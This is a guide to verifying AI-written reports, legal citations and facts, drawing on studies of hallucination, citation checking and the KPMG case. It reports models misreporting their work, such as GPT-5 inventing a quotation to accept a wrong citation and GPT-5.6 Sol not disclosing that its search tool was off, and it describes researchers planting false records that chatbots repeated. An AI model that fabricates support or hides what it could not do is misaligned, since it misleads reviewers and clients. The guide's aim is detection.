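|---|---|---|
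| The source exists | An invented case | An invented study |
| It supports the claim | A real case that does not state the rule | A study of older patients cited for patients of all ages |
| It applies in this context | A California court order cited as binding in British Columbia | A US price used as the cost of treatment in England |
| It is current | A rule that the legislature has since amended | A clinical guideline that its publisher has withdrawn |
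| It has the status the document gives it | A dissent presented as the court's ruling | A press release presented as audited results |

Whether a source supports a claim depends on context, so a source can support a claim in one document but not the same claim in another. The 30-day appeal limit, for example, was wrong for the user who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs but would be right for a dispute between two private parties. A reviewer who compared the answer with the cited rule but didn't know who the parties were would miss the error.

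Some conditions also require information from outside the source. You can't tell from a court's opinion whether a higher court later overturned it. Lawyers look this up in a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case. According to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, the free database CourtListener has no information about whether a precedent is still good law. Someone relying on free databases may therefore be able to confirm what a case says but not that it still applies.

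Lawyers often disagree about what a source supports, which is one objection to checking warrant. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that a claim can have warrant even if a court would reject it. A lawyer may argue for a change in the law, as long as the document describes the current law accurately, presents the change as an argument and discloses the authority against it. When sources conflict, the checker should record that the law is unsettled.

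The time required is a stronger objection. For a test question in a narrow field, they estimate that listing the claims and linking them to sources takes 10 to 20 minutes, and that legal review adds 20 to 40 minutes if the question is difficult. No firm could do this for every sentence, so they limit it to consequential claims.

### A consulting report with 45 footnotes

KPMG, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm, published the report *Total Experience* in October 2025. It includes case studies of organizations around the world that supposedly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the 45 footnotes attached to these case studies.

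Five references match a real source, allowing for small errors in the author or year. Another 28 seem to refer to a real source but have an altered title, author or date. GPTZero labelled 16 of these "hallucination" and the other 12 "unsure". The remaining 12 references are too vague to trace.

GPTZero's staff then compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were cited for in the case studies. They judged that 12 sources supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. The counts below combine the two sets of verdicts, which GPTZero published in separate tables.

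| Verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 33 |

Only one of the five sound references fully supports its claim, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations. These numbers are too small to show that garbled references are more reliable. But a reviewer who checked only whether the sources exist would have passed two sound references whose sources do not support the claim, and might have rejected a garbled reference to the launch of a home electrification service in Australia, even though its source supports the case study. Even if all 12 untraceable references supported their claims, only 24 of the 45 references would do so.

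In 11 of the 14 failures, GPTZero noted that the source did not describe AI agents. A case study of the East Japan Railway Company described AI agents recommending trips and predicting disruptions, but the cited press release dates from 2019 and does not mention AI. The source for a case study of KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, does mention agents, but they are human, so searching the page for the word "agents" would not have revealed the problem.

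Another case study describes the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents for real-time analysis. The closest match for its reference is a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in Qurrent, a Swedish startup. The release doesn't mention AI agents, smart appliances or electric vehicles, all of which appear in the case study. The case study also describes a product for commercial and industrial customers as if it ran in people's homes. It therefore gets the company, the strength of the claim and its scope wrong.

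Some failures are easier to repair. One footnote seems to be two paragraphs too late, so its source may support an earlier claim. The source cited for the case study of Doctolib, a medical booking company, supports part of it, but the report's user numbers seem to date from 2022.

GPTZero sells a tool for finding hallucinated citations and promotes it in the article, so it benefits from finding many errors. It also had to guess which sources many of the references pointed to, and a wrong guess could make a sound claim look unsupported. A few of its labels are doubtful. It marked one source as partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor one, which concerns the source's quality rather than whether it supports the claim, and it gave no reason for one of the 14 failures.

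However, independent evidence supports its main finding. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a republished Financial Times article, quotes four organizations in the case studies. The bank UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called its case study "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading".

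The fourth was the National Health Service (NHS) in Greater Manchester. KPMG's report said it used AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The footnote led to a press release about an AI tool for diagnosing lung cancer. A spokesperson said the claim "doesn't really align" with the release. GPTZero had marked all four citations as unsupported. The reference for UBS was one of the five that exist, so it would have passed an existence check.

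KPMG removed the report from its websites in June 2026 and began an investigation. A spokesperson said the firm's guidelines already required staff to validate AI content and verify independent sources. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* asks what oversight KPMG applies to work for clients. Outsiders can't answer that by checking footnotes, because most client reports are private.

By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated some of its claims. A consultant who cited the report's claim about UBS's use of AI agents would have cited a real source that fully supported it, but the claim was false. When a source repeats a claim, the reviewer should trace the claim to its original source.

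### How well AI models check support

Reading every cited passage takes time, so firms may want a model to do some of it. Verma tested 14 model configurations on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Some of the citations contained one of three types of planted error. Verma gave each model the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation had no pinpoint, and asked it to judge whether the citation supported the claim and explain its answer.

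| Planted error | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited earlier in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| The right case but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The result in the first row is impressive, but a case on an unrelated subject is easy to reject. The second row is a better guide to real drafts, because a language model that cites the wrong case probably cites one on the same subject.

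The models did worst when the cited page came from the right case but discussed something else. In one example, a court opinion quoted a case on the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and supplied a quotation that does not appear on that page.

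In about two-thirds of the wrong pinpoint citations that GPT-5 missed, its explanation described the page as expressly stating something that wasn't there. A reviewer should therefore not accept a checker's explanation as evidence. One safeguard is to have the model copy out the supporting sentence, then search the page for it with ordinary software.

The same kind of text search would help check quotations in the draft. When GPT-5 missed a wrong pinpoint on a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. Finding a string of words doesn't require a language model, and a text search won't report a match that isn't there.

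The value of a checker also depends on how many correct citations it flags. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort caught 59.8% of wrong pinpoints and had a false positive rate (the share of correct items that a check wrongly flags) of 13.1%. Suppose a document has 200 citations and 10 of them have the wrong pinpoint. The model would find

10 × 0.598 ≈ 6

of the wrong pinpoints and miss 4. It would also flag

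190 × 0.131 ≈ 25

correct citations. The reviewer would have to read 31 flagged citations to find 6 errors, and 4 of the 169 unflagged ones would still be wrong. The check would reduce the error rate among unflagged citations from 5% to about 2.4%, which is useful but not enough for a lawyer who has to sign the document.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page, reject pages that were merely on the right topic, and describe a page as expressly stating something only if the words or a close paraphrase were there. The table applies the results for court opinions to the same 200 citations.

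| Model and prompt | Wrong pinpoints found (out of 10) | Correct citations flagged (out of 190) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, ordinary prompt | 6 | 25 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, stricter prompt | 7 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 4 | 8 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 5 | 10 | 35% |

With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 finds about one more error but raises 12 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 also finds about one more error, with only two more false alarms, but it still misses half of the errors. Across all the models, the stricter prompt raised both recall and false positives, so the models became more likely to flag any claim as well as better at finding errors.

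True recall may be slightly higher than measured, because some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations agreed with the intended answers 84–88% of the time. Verma didn't measure how many of the same errors a lawyer would catch.

### Checkers that have to find the source themselves

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson set a harder task, because their AI agents had to look up the cited cases. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and added a set of AI-written case summaries. The agents could search the web and CourtListener. The table compares GPT-5, running in the researchers' own agent software, with Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic.

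| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Recall, non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, name and number from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

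GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about three in five of the passages it flagged were correct. Claude Code had the better F1 score although it missed more than a third of the errors, including nearly all the wrong pinpoints. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which few users would do. A lawyer about to file a brief would probably prefer GPT-5's results, because looking up a correct citation does far less harm than misrepresenting a case to a judge. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code's.

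Precision would be lower in a carefully written brief. About a quarter of the citations in the test collection contained a planted error. A careful brief would have a lower error rate, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

Limited access to sources also hurt the agents' performance. Many cases have official page numbers only in Westlaw or Lexis, and about one in five of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. No one can verify a pinpoint citation without page numbers. This may be why Claude Code did so badly on pinpoints, whereas the models in Verma's test received the cited page.

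Missing cases also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25%, and Claude Code about 11%. The better agents tried other searches before deciding. A firm with a subscription to a legal database could avoid many of these errors by giving the checker the full text of each case, with page numbers.

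GPT-5 also ran out of steps. The researchers allowed 30 for each excerpt, and more than a third of the misses they analysed happened because the agent reached that limit. It often wasted steps repeating a search that had already failed. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, but the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000, so a checker would need to work through a real brief in small pieces.

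Newer models may do better, but in the test with missing holdings, Demir found a similar trade-off with a new type of model that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a holding in 30.1% of the questions where none was correct, a lower rate than any text-generating model's. But it answered "none" to 26.2% of the questions that had a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for every text-generating model. Users can set the probability at which Jev abstains to choose which kind of error it makes more often.

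### Legal research tools that retrieve real law

Westlaw and Lexis also sell AI research assistants that search their databases before answering. Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known early test of such tools and, according to Demir, found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The companies had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

A public defender interviewed by Cheong and colleagues in 2025 had the same problem with both companies' tools. If a lawyer asks whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as allowing the defence under certain conditions. The answer sounds reasonable, but the case doesn't support it. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

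Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for comparing laws across US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance, and took the correct answers from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%.

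Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct. Lexis's tool was correct more often when it answered "yes" (69%), but it found just 29% of the rules.

Many of Westlaw's errors were unsupported citations. One question asked whether a state could deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. The tool wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, often because it had found a law on deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. Those laws are real and on a related subject, but they don't authorize deductions for overpaid food stamps.

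A third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. The researchers examined its 181 apparent false positives and found that 135 were rules the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's score to 92%.

Comparing that 92% directly with the commercial tools' scores would be unfair, because the researchers did not fully correct those scores. They checked the commercial tools' apparent false positives on three questions, and 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis's 8 were actually correct. If Westlaw's rate held across the whole test, its accuracy would rise by about four percentage points and still be far below STARA's. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

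How a lawyer uses the tool can also affect its answers. When the researchers asked the Lexis tool about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers to a sample of 24 questions changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool returned "yes" for all 24 questions both ways.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had built from two search methods and four language models, using questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, depending on the system and the law.

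Error rates per claim were much lower. The system with the fewest errors, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, hallucinated 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of the answers had at least one hallucinated claim. Its answers on the civil code had a similar rate per claim (1.2%) but were less than half as long, and 8.3% of them contained an error. A lawyer reading a vendor's accuracy figures should ask whether they are per claim or per answer.

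Neither search method was consistently better. On the GDPR, replacing the keyword search with one that matches by meaning raised the share of answers with an error from 20.1% to 36.2% for GPT-5, but lowered it from 30.9% to 20.1% for GPT-4. A firm that changes the model or the search method should therefore test the whole system again.

In another test with 142 questions written by legal experts, questions with a false assumption also produced high hallucination rates. If a lawyer asks which exception covers a client when none exists, the tool may invent one and cite a real article of the law for it. Reading the cited article would reveal the mistake.

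## Checking facts against independent records

The hospital passage has no citation for two figures, the client's 12,000 discharges and the £3,000 cost of a readmission, so the reviewer has no source to check. If asked for one, the model may invent it. The reviewer needs a record that is independent of the draft and would show a different figure if the draft were wrong.

The right record to check depends on where the fact should have come from. The client supplied its own discharge data, so the reviewer should compare the 12,000 with that file. The £3,000 may be the client's own cost, which should also match a supplied file. It may instead be a typical cost for hospitals across the country, which is a fact about the world. The reviewer can't tell which from the passage, and so has to ask the writer before choosing a record.

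*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations. A statement can pass a check for one and fail a check for the other. If the client's file counts transfers between its hospitals as discharges, the report may copy the figure of 12,000 discharges correctly and still overstate how many patients went home.

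### Facts about the world

The most useful record is usually one that somebody made at the time for their own purposes, such as a set of accounts or a court docket.

| Kind of fact | Where to look | Detail that often differs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | The accounts, survey or official statistics that first gave it | Year, unit or group of people |
| Date | Court docket, official gazette or company filing | Announcement or start date |
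| Name or job title | Professional or company register | Title held then or now |
| Event | Minutes, press releases or news reports from the time | Planned or completed |
| Attributed remark | Recording, official transcript or the speaker's own text | Exact words and occasion |

Searching for a description of the quantity is better than searching for the number. A search for "£3,000 readmission" favours pages that contain that number, including any that copied it from one another, while a search for "average cost of an emergency readmission" may find an official tariff even if its price is different. The reviewer then checks that the record measures the same thing, because the average price of an emergency admission may differ greatly from the cost of a readmission after heart surgery.

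A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when the record is meant to be complete. A medical register should list every licensed doctor, so a missing name strongly suggests that the person has no licence. Newspapers don't report every meeting, so finding no news story is weak evidence that a meeting never happened.

A reviewer can often settle a claim with one email to the person or organization it describes. The reviewer quotes the exact claim, asks whether it is correct and when it became so, and requests a document that shows it. For example, UBS could have told KPMG before publication that the case study about UBS's AI agents was wrong.

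The date matters because the answer can change. *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, a collection from Willison's software blog, describes how ChatGPT told people in 2025 that the sheet music service Soundslice could import guitar tablature typed as plain text. The company learned of this false claim because users kept trying to import tablature. It then built the feature, so the claim became true.

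People may also deny a claim that embarrasses them or confirm one that flatters them, so the reviewer should ask for a document as well as a reply. A neutral question about a single fact is enough, so the reviewer doesn't have to share a confidential draft.

### Facts that should come from a supplied file

For this kind of fact, the reviewer needs the same file the model received, in the same version and with every attachment. The reviewer checks each name, number, date and dose in the document against the file, then reads the file for anything important that the document leaves out.

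A detail that isn't in the file fails the check even if it is probably true. For example, a summary of a patient's record fails if it adds that the patient takes aspirin, even if many such patients do. Xu and colleagues call such additions "baseless information", but use the term only for tasks that require the model to keep to the supplied text.

Matching names and numbers is not enough, because a summary can reverse what the source reported. In Cossio's example, an article describes the US drug regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but in the summary the regulator rejects it. The regulator, the vaccine and the year could all match, so the reviewer has to compare the verbs too.

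A model may also describe a file it failed to read. Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a PDF with one white page and one black page, and the model described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. The larger GPT-4.1 described both pages correctly. Before relying on a summary of a scanned file, a reviewer can ask the model for a detail that appears only in that file, such as a reference number on the last page.

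In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

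If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Rates elsewhere may differ, because the models are older than today's and some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a note-writing system.

Comparing a note with its transcript will not reveal errors in the transcript. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented words added violence to an innocent remark. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer.

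The researchers found likely inventions by transcribing the same audio twice, because invented text tended to change between runs. A reviewer can do the same, then listen to the recording where the transcripts differ and where there are long pauses, drug names or doses. If no recording survives, the best remaining record may be what the people in the room remember, so the reviewer should check with them the same day.

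### Quotations and attributed remarks

A model can easily produce a plausible quotation from a public figure. In May 2026, the New York Times corrected an article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. According to the editors' note, which Willison reproduces, an AI tool had turned a summary of Poilievre's views into a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The corrected article quotes an April speech, in which Poilievre did not call politicians who had changed sides "turncoats".

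Later that month, the newspaper found a similar problem in a book. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects the concept of truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research. He says he marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Five days after publication, the New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations, and he confirmed they were AI hallucinations.

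The faults varied, and no single check would have been sure to find them all:

- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that a quotation misrepresented her views on emotions. A checker who knew her work might have noticed.
- Meredith Broussard's words came from a radio interview, but Rosenbaum attributed them to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. If a checker had asked her only whether she had said them, she could have truthfully said yes. Searching the book would have exposed the error.
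- A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he said it did not misrepresent him. Only a word-by-word comparison with the original would have found them.

Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggests that the quotations got through because fact-checkers are used to assuming that a writer copied a direct quotation word for word from its source. That assumption is usually reasonable when the writer worked from a recording or a book, but not when a model supplied the words. Rosenbaum's procedure also depended on his notes marking which quotations came from AI, so any he forgot to mark may never have reached the fact-checker.

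Ordinary checking can still work on quotations. Wired had published an excerpt from the book, and its editors later said they had verified every quotation in the excerpt. For each quotation, a reviewer should find the recording, transcript or text, compare every word, and confirm the speaker and occasion. If that fails, the reviewer can ask the speaker when and where they said it, which is harder to answer from a vague memory than "Did you say this?"

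A paraphrase such as "Barrett believes that..." still attributes a view to her, so it needs a source even without quotation marks. Some invented remarks are impossible to disprove because nobody has a record of everything a person has said. Xu and colleagues call these "fictional attribution", a category that covers claims and quotations about real people or things that reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. The writer therefore has to show that the person made the remark, because the reviewer can't be expected to disprove it.

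### Asking the model again

Looking up every fact takes time, so researchers have developed ways to estimate which facts a model is likely to have made up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) introduced a well-known method that needs no outside record. It involves running the same question through the model several times and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

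Suppose the software asks ten times what a hospital readmission costs. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "£3,000" and "about three thousand pounds" count as one answer. It then calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the answers in each group and the sum covers all the groups. If four answers give £3,000, three give £2,400 and three give £3,800, the result is

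H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 1.09

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0. The software flags the fact if H is above a threshold, which the user sets by trying the method on questions with known answers. For a longer text, it first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

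This works best when a model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday would give an H of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. But a model that gives the same false answer ten times scores 0, the same as one that is right ten times. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and do not claim it finds falsehoods a model has learned consistently.

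The method can also raise false alarms, because readmission costs vary between conditions and years, so a vague question can have several correct answers. The reviewer should ask for the cost of a particular kind of readmission in a particular year.

Two later methods improve the measurement. Kernel language entropy makes it more precise by using degrees of similarity between answers, so "£3,000" and "£3,100" need not count as completely different. Semantic entropy probes reduce the computation by estimating the entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. This avoids repeated questions but requires access to the model's internals. Both methods still measure uncertainty within one model, so they can miss a false answer that the model gives consistently.

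### Models that decline to answer

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, asks a model questions with known answers, labels the ones it gets right as "sure" and the rest as "unsure", and trains it on the labelled answers. Training can also penalize wrong answers but not abstentions, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

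*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so a model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 at its highest effort setting. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

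The two scores come from different versions of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so these changes probably don't explain the improvement.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

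hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the old version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, answered 67.2% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Dividing the same number of wrong answers by a different total gives a very different percentage.

| Question | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.1 |
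|---|---|---|
| How many of all the questions did it answer wrongly? | Wrong / all questions | 23.8% |
| How many of its attempts were wrong? | Wrong / attempted | 25.5% |
| When it didn't give a correct answer, how often did it give a wrong one? | Wrong / not correct | 72.6% |

The older Fable 5 had a lower hallucination rate (63.6%) than Fable 5.1, but also lower accuracy (65.4%). Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the two models had the same net score. A client may still prefer Fable 5, because a wrong figure in a report can do more harm than a gap that someone has to fill.

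Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4%, so each answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67. The Gemini models score no higher than 64, so they must have left at least about a third of the questions without a complete answer.

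There is a good case for using the more cautious model to draft professional documents, because a reviewer can see a gap but may not notice an invented figure. The firm then needs time to fill the gaps. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate at 8%, so the rate alone is a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis' own overall model ranking gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding hallucination.

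These rates come from hard questions that test what a model can recall, so they don't predict the share of false claims in a report whose writer used search. They also don't measure how often a model misreports documents it was given. Artificial Analysis separately tests models on 120 legal tasks from the AI company Harvey. The test checks each finished document against the task's source files and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

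Developers' own figures can be harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, followed changes to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Astra did better than Sol in every version, but a buyer who compared Astra's 2% with another company's figure would have been misled.

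Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI chose conversations especially likely to produce hallucinations, so it warns that the rates should be much higher than in normal use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but not for estimating how many errors a report will contain.

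### Checkers that search

Checkers such as SAFE, which uses Google Search, compare each claim with web pages, so they can catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time it is asked. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to find factual errors in GPT-5.2's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts.

Search fills gaps in the checker's knowledge. Xu and colleagues blame their detector's poor results on recalled facts mainly on a lack of background knowledge, especially in smaller models. In their example, an answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models, although TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. A detector without that knowledge has no basis for flagging the answer, but a search would quickly reveal the mistake.

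The reviewer should confirm that the search took place. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and measured how often the final answer failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Each verdict of "supported" should therefore include a link and the supporting passage, so that a person can open some of the links.

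The wording of the request also affects the answer. Mike Caulfield, whose work Willison discusses, found that Google's AI search usually handled misinformation about an old photograph correctly but sometimes repeated it. He recommends asking for the evidence for and against a claim, then for the most recent information and how it changes the assessment. This makes the model look beyond the first pages that agree with the claim. Caulfield doesn't call the wrong answers hallucinations, because the model had correctly summarized web pages that were wrong.

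### False records and repeated claims

A search-based checker can be misled by false pages even if it reads them accurately. In December 2024, Google's AI Overview gave a plot, directors and a release date for *Encanto 2*, a Disney sequel that doesn't exist. Willison traced the details to a website where fans post ideas for films. The release date had passed four months earlier, which should have made a careful reader suspicious.

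Researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg created false records to see whether chatbots would repeat them. Between March and May 2024, they posted a blog article and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented condition in which blue light from screens causes sore eyes and dark skin around them. Several chatbots then presented it as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

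A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, several AI systems began to give corrected answers.

Bixonimania would have passed both kinds of automated check. If a chatbot consistently described it as real, its answers would have had a semantic entropy of 0. A search would have found a blog article, two preprints and a journal paper, which all lead back to the same research team. KPMG's false case studies also seemed better supported after trade publications repeated them.

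Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of four sources has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact. The chance that all four are wrong is 0.01% (0.1⁴) if their errors are independent, but 10% if three of them copied the fourth.

The reviewer should count the independent origins of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. To find them, the reviewer traces each page's sources back to someone who observed, measured or decided the thing in question. If several pages use the same unusual wording or oddly precise figure, they probably share an origin, even if none of them cites it. A medical claim can be checked separately with a specialist or against a standard classification of diseases.

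The reviewer should then read the original in full, including the parts a summary would leave out. The bixonimania preprints list the lead author's employer as Asteria Horizon University, which does not exist, and thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

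## Checking the reasoning

The £5.4 million estimate in the hospital passage would be wrong even if lookups had confirmed that the study exists and reports rates of 18.0% and 15.3%, that the client's records show 12,000 discharges a year, and that its accounts put the cost of a readmission at £3,000. A lookup compares a statement with an existing record, but nobody had calculated this client's savings before the consultant did. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the estimate follows from the other figures.

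### The corrected hospital calculation

Both rates are shares of discharges. At 18.0%, the client's 12,000 discharges would lead to 2,160 readmissions, and at 15.3% they would lead to 1,836. The number avoided is

12,000 × (0.180 − 0.153) = 12,000 × 0.027 = 324

Avoiding 324 readmissions a year at £3,000 each would save £972,000. The passage's figures of 1,800 readmissions and £5.4 million are more than five times the correct ones.

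The rate fell by 2.7 percentage points, which is 15% of its starting value (2.7 / 18.0). Applying that 15% to the 2,160 readmissions gives the same result, 324.

A plausibility test reveals the error without checking any sources. At a readmission rate of 18%, the client has only 2,160 readmissions. Avoiding 1,800 of them would leave 360, a rate of 3%, but the hospitals in the study only got down to 15.3%.

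The £972,000 still depends on the unstated premises in the reviewer's table, and the corrected arithmetic reveals another. If the readmission rate is 9%, the client has 1,080 readmissions a year. A 15% reduction would avoid 162 of them, but a fall of 2.7 percentage points would avoid 324. The two methods agree only if the client's rate is 18%, and the passage gives no reason to prefer either. The writer should justify the choice or report both results.

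### Six kinds of reasoning failure

| Failure | Example in a hospital report | Check likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong base or unit | It applies a 15% fall in readmissions to all discharges | Recomputation, or changing an input |
| Wrong rule or method | It averages nine hospitals' rates without allowing for their sizes | A second analysis done blind |
| Invalid inference | It concludes that planning caused the fall because the fall came afterwards | Looking for other explanations |
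| Omitted premise or counter-evidence | It leaves out the cost of the programme, or new clinics that opened at the same time | Working back from the conclusion |
| Data silently dropped or filled in | Two hospitals vanish when the analyst merges tables, or an average replaces a missing month | Counting rows and totals at each step |
| Errors that cancel out | It counts 1,800 avoided readmissions at £540 each and arrives at the correct £972,000 | Checking each step, or changing an input |

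A model can make several of these errors in answering one request. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine an analyst who asks which region earned the most per active customer in the previous quarter, excluding customers on trial accounts. The system would still name a region if it added up revenue instead of averaging it, left the trial accounts in, grouped customers by sales office, or used the calendar quarter when the company reports by fiscal quarter.

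A legal answer can include an accurate citation and still state the wrong rule. The answer that gave 30 days to appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs cited a real rule but applied the part meant for ordinary cases.

When data is missing, a model can write a confident account of something that never happened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one AI system, describes a logging bug that saved a web error page in place of industry news. The model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

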